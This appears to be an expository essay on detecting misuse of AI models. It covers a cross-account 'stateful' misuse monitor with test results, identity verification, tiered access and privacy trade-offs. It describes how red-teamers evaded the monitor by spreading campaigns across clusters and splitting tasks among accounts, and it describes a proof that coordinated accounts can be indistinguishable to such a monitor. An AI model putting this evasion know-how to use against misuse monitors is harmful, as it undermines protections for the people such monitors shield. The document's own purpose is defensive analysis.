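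An ordinary misuse monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness. The system then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers and compares it with the averages of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from all users. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster and drops duplicates. When several entries in a cluster are moderately suspicious and their combined score passes a threshold, or when a new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Comparing a request with a limited number of averages is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

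Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated traffic, hiding campaigns to solve cybersecurity exercises among harmless conversations about coding and other tasks. The standard monitor used the same language model but judged each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
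| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, less strict | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, less strict | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Brown and colleagues write that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points when harmless conversations outnumber attacks by ten to one and 11 points at a hundred to one, and the false positive rates differ. It does show that the task gets harder, since to catch about 85% of campaigns the stateful monitor has to flag 4.3% of harmless conversations at a hundred to one, compared with roughly 3% or less at ten to one. On a real service the ratio could easily be 10,000 to one, and nearly all alarms would then be false because of the base rates discussed earlier.

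Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor under 1,159 user names, with a full view of its scores and clusters. The researchers had built the monitor to catch tasks split into parts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same approach under different names. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text within a single conversation improved detection only up to about 8,000 tokens.

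If Nadia returns under a new name and reuses a sequence of messages that worked before, the provider can try to match it to the earlier one. The monitor therefore makes it harder to start again, because old methods are riskier to reuse even if the provider doesn't know who she is.

The attackers also exposed two weaknesses. They could sometimes spread a campaign over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. Another risk is that honest people also ask similar things at the same time. Thirty students with the same security assignment, or Omar and his colleagues preparing the same course, would produce a cluster of related and mildly suspicious requests from separate accounts.

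### A limit on what the records can show

Suppose ten accounts each ask one ordinary question. The accounts might belong to ten strangers, or Nadia might control all ten and combine the answers on her own computer. If the provider's records are the same in both cases, including the requests, their timing and the account details, a monitor that relies on those records can't tell the cases apart, so it can stop Nadia only by refusing the ten strangers as well.

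Sun and colleagues prove this even for a monitor with unlimited computing power and a perfect understanding of what each request could be used for, so neither a better classifier nor more data computed from the same records would help.

The proof doesn't contradict the results of Brown and colleagues, whose monitor worked when attackers left similar traces in different accounts. It covers cases where a campaign's records don't differ from those of unrelated users. Nobody knows how many real campaigns hide their traces that well, and doing so takes effort, so cross-account monitoring is still worth having. But against the most careful coalitions, a provider needs something from outside its records. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, a cost for new ones, or control over how people can use the answers.

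### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What a fresh start then requires | Honest people who bear most of the burden | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Another fee | People with little money | Wealthy attackers and users of stolen cards |
| Probation | Time, or an old account | Every newcomer | Patient attackers |
| Identity check | Another person's document and face | People without accepted documents or with reasons to stay anonymous | Groups that recruit people with genuine documents |
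| Verified access for professionals | A credible job or organisation | Students, freelancers and people between jobs | Dishonest insiders |
| Information shared between providers | A new identity at every company | Anyone whom one company bans by mistake | Users of models they can run themselves |

A fee has an advantage over probation because the provider receives what the newcomer pays. But a fee high enough to deter wealthy users can shut out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a poor player values money 100 times as much as a wealthy one, and 10% of players leave in each period. On their payoffs, a poor player would pay at most 10 for a lifetime of cooperation, while the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from betraying people and starting again. A deposit that the provider returns to well-behaved users would be fairer, though they would still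 need the money at the start, and a user banned by mistake would lose both the deposit and the account.

Identity checks are another way to make starting again harder. OpenAI has required identity documents from organisations that want to use its advanced models through its API since April 2025, according to ifeng's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026). It accepts only physical documents, and each one can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) describes this as a way to stop people from hoarding accounts for resale.

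Anthropic also asks for identification in some cases. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists a physical government document with a photo and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number. In June 2026 the company announced that some users with flagged accounts might have to provide a document, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. A spokesperson said this would apply to a small group and allow them to appeal instead of losing their accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

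An identity check shows who someone is but little about what they intend. Nadia has a passport and would pass. The check matters if the provider later bans her, because she can't easily produce a second passport with her face on it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), a paper about AI agents that overstate their abilities, gives a condition that also applies here: a check separates honest parties from dishonest ones only if faking it is more trouble than it's worth to the dishonest ones. Borrowing a relative's passport may be too much trouble for someone who wants a few scam messages, but it would hardly deter a criminal group that can pay recruits.

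Verified access also depends on what the person needs the help for. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 have the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders meet fewer refusals in work such as analysing malware and checking that a security fix works. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification and closer account controls, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for jobs such as authorised penetration tests. OpenAI says it continues to block malicious activity such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

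This programme would suit the security professional who wanted to show her managers that a published flaw was exploitable. In OpenAI's example, the default model refuses this kind of request, but the version for vetted defenders fulfils it. Since June 2026, individual members with access to the most permissive models have also had to protect their accounts against phishing, and organisations can confirm that they already have such protection. This makes a trusted account harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a member from misusing it or willingly handing it over.

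Providers can also warn each other, which makes a ban harder to escape because a banned user can otherwise switch to a competitor the same day. Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns partly by sharing data with other laboratories and verifying accounts more strictly. Sharing technical signs of a reseller's network seems reasonable, since they reveal little about any individual. A shared list of banned people would be much more dangerous. If one company wrongly listed someone, that person could lose access to every major assistant at once, and the other companies would have no transcript to check the accusation against.

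None of these measures detects a group of people working together when each has a genuine document and an ordinary account. Against such a group, the provider can only limit what it gives to everyone without verified access, including honest users.

### Privacy and wrongful exclusion

People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages, debts and crimes. Many would say less if the provider had their passport on file, and some would stop asking. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity, and that whistleblowers and political dissidents need to keep what they do in one part of life from causing harm in another. An assistant's memory increases the need for anonymity, because a single account may hold years of such conversations and a legal name would connect all of them to one person.

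Users have to trust a company's promise to handle their documents carefully. Anthropic says that Persona, which carries out its identity checks, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic also says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on them, but that it may have to disclose data in response to valid legal demands. SC Media reports that users have criticised Persona's data retention policies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, notes the concerns about biometric data in particular. If such data leaks, users can't change their face as they would a password.

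Identification may also do less good than its supporters expect. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, a survey of research on public debate, disputes the common assumption that people behave better under their real names, and argues that identification can make misinformation worse in a polarised setting. These findings apply only loosely to assistants, because private chats have no audience. The best reason for identity checks on an assistant is that they make bans harder to evade, which holds whether or not real names improve behaviour.

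Some honest people will fail the checks. Anthropic doesn't accept expired or damaged documents, temporary paper ones, or digital versions such as a driving licence on a phone. It allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still can't pass, but retaking a photo won't help someone who has no valid document.

Even a low failure rate on identity checks matters when most flagged users are honest. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example flagged about 25,000 harmless sessions along with 85 adversarial ones. Suppose each session belongs to a different user and the provider asks all of them for identification. If only 2% of the honest users can't or won't complete the check, about 500 honest people lose their accounts. The 85 adversarial users may well keep theirs, since most of them probably have a valid document.

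People can also lose access to content without knowing it. In January 2026 OpenAI began using signals such as account age and hours of activity to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18. According to ifeng, ChatGPT then hid potentially harmful content from those users without telling them. An adult mistaken for a minor could lift the restriction by proving their age, but would have to notice it first.

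Reliable identification also makes the effects of a mistaken ban last longer. Today, an honest person banned by mistake can open another account as easily as an abuser can, but a ban that follows the person prevents this. In Friedman and Resnick's model, permanent names work well with a rule that punishes a lapse for a single period, so an accidental defection brings only a brief penalty. A provider that ties accounts to real people should likewise prefer restrictions that expire, and should have someone review appeals. Anthropic has a form for users who think it banned them wrongly, but such a form helps only if the reviewer can see what caused the ban and has the authority to reverse it.

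A provider may be able to prevent repeat accounts without learning anyone's name. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person one pseudonym for each service, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. They explain the cryptography by analogy with an envelope. The applicant seals a new pseudonym inside it with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that the person has not applied before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym, which the applicant can now use. The service knows that the user has only one pseudonym, and the intermediary doesn't know which one it is.

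The scheme has practical weaknesses. An intermediary that watches when new pseudonyms appear may guess who owns them, unless people wait a while before using theirs. Someone still has to check real documents, so people without them remain excluded. Owners could also sell their pseudonyms, though each person would have only one to sell.

A simpler way to protect privacy is to ask for less information. When ChatGPT users prove their age, OpenAI is told only that they are adults, according to Huxiu. Providers can also limit who has to prove anything. *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms to Counter Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) proposes letting small accounts keep full pseudonymity and requiring a private link to a legal identity only for accounts with greater reach. An assistant's users have no comparable reach, but a provider could set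 the requirement by how dangerous the requested help is. Nearly all requests, including spreadsheet work and health questions, would need no identification. The provider would ask for it only when a clean account record could never be enough to justify giving the help.

Confirmation from Omar's employer would be enough, and it could leave out his name. A passport scan would give the provider his name, address and face without showing that he trains bank staff.
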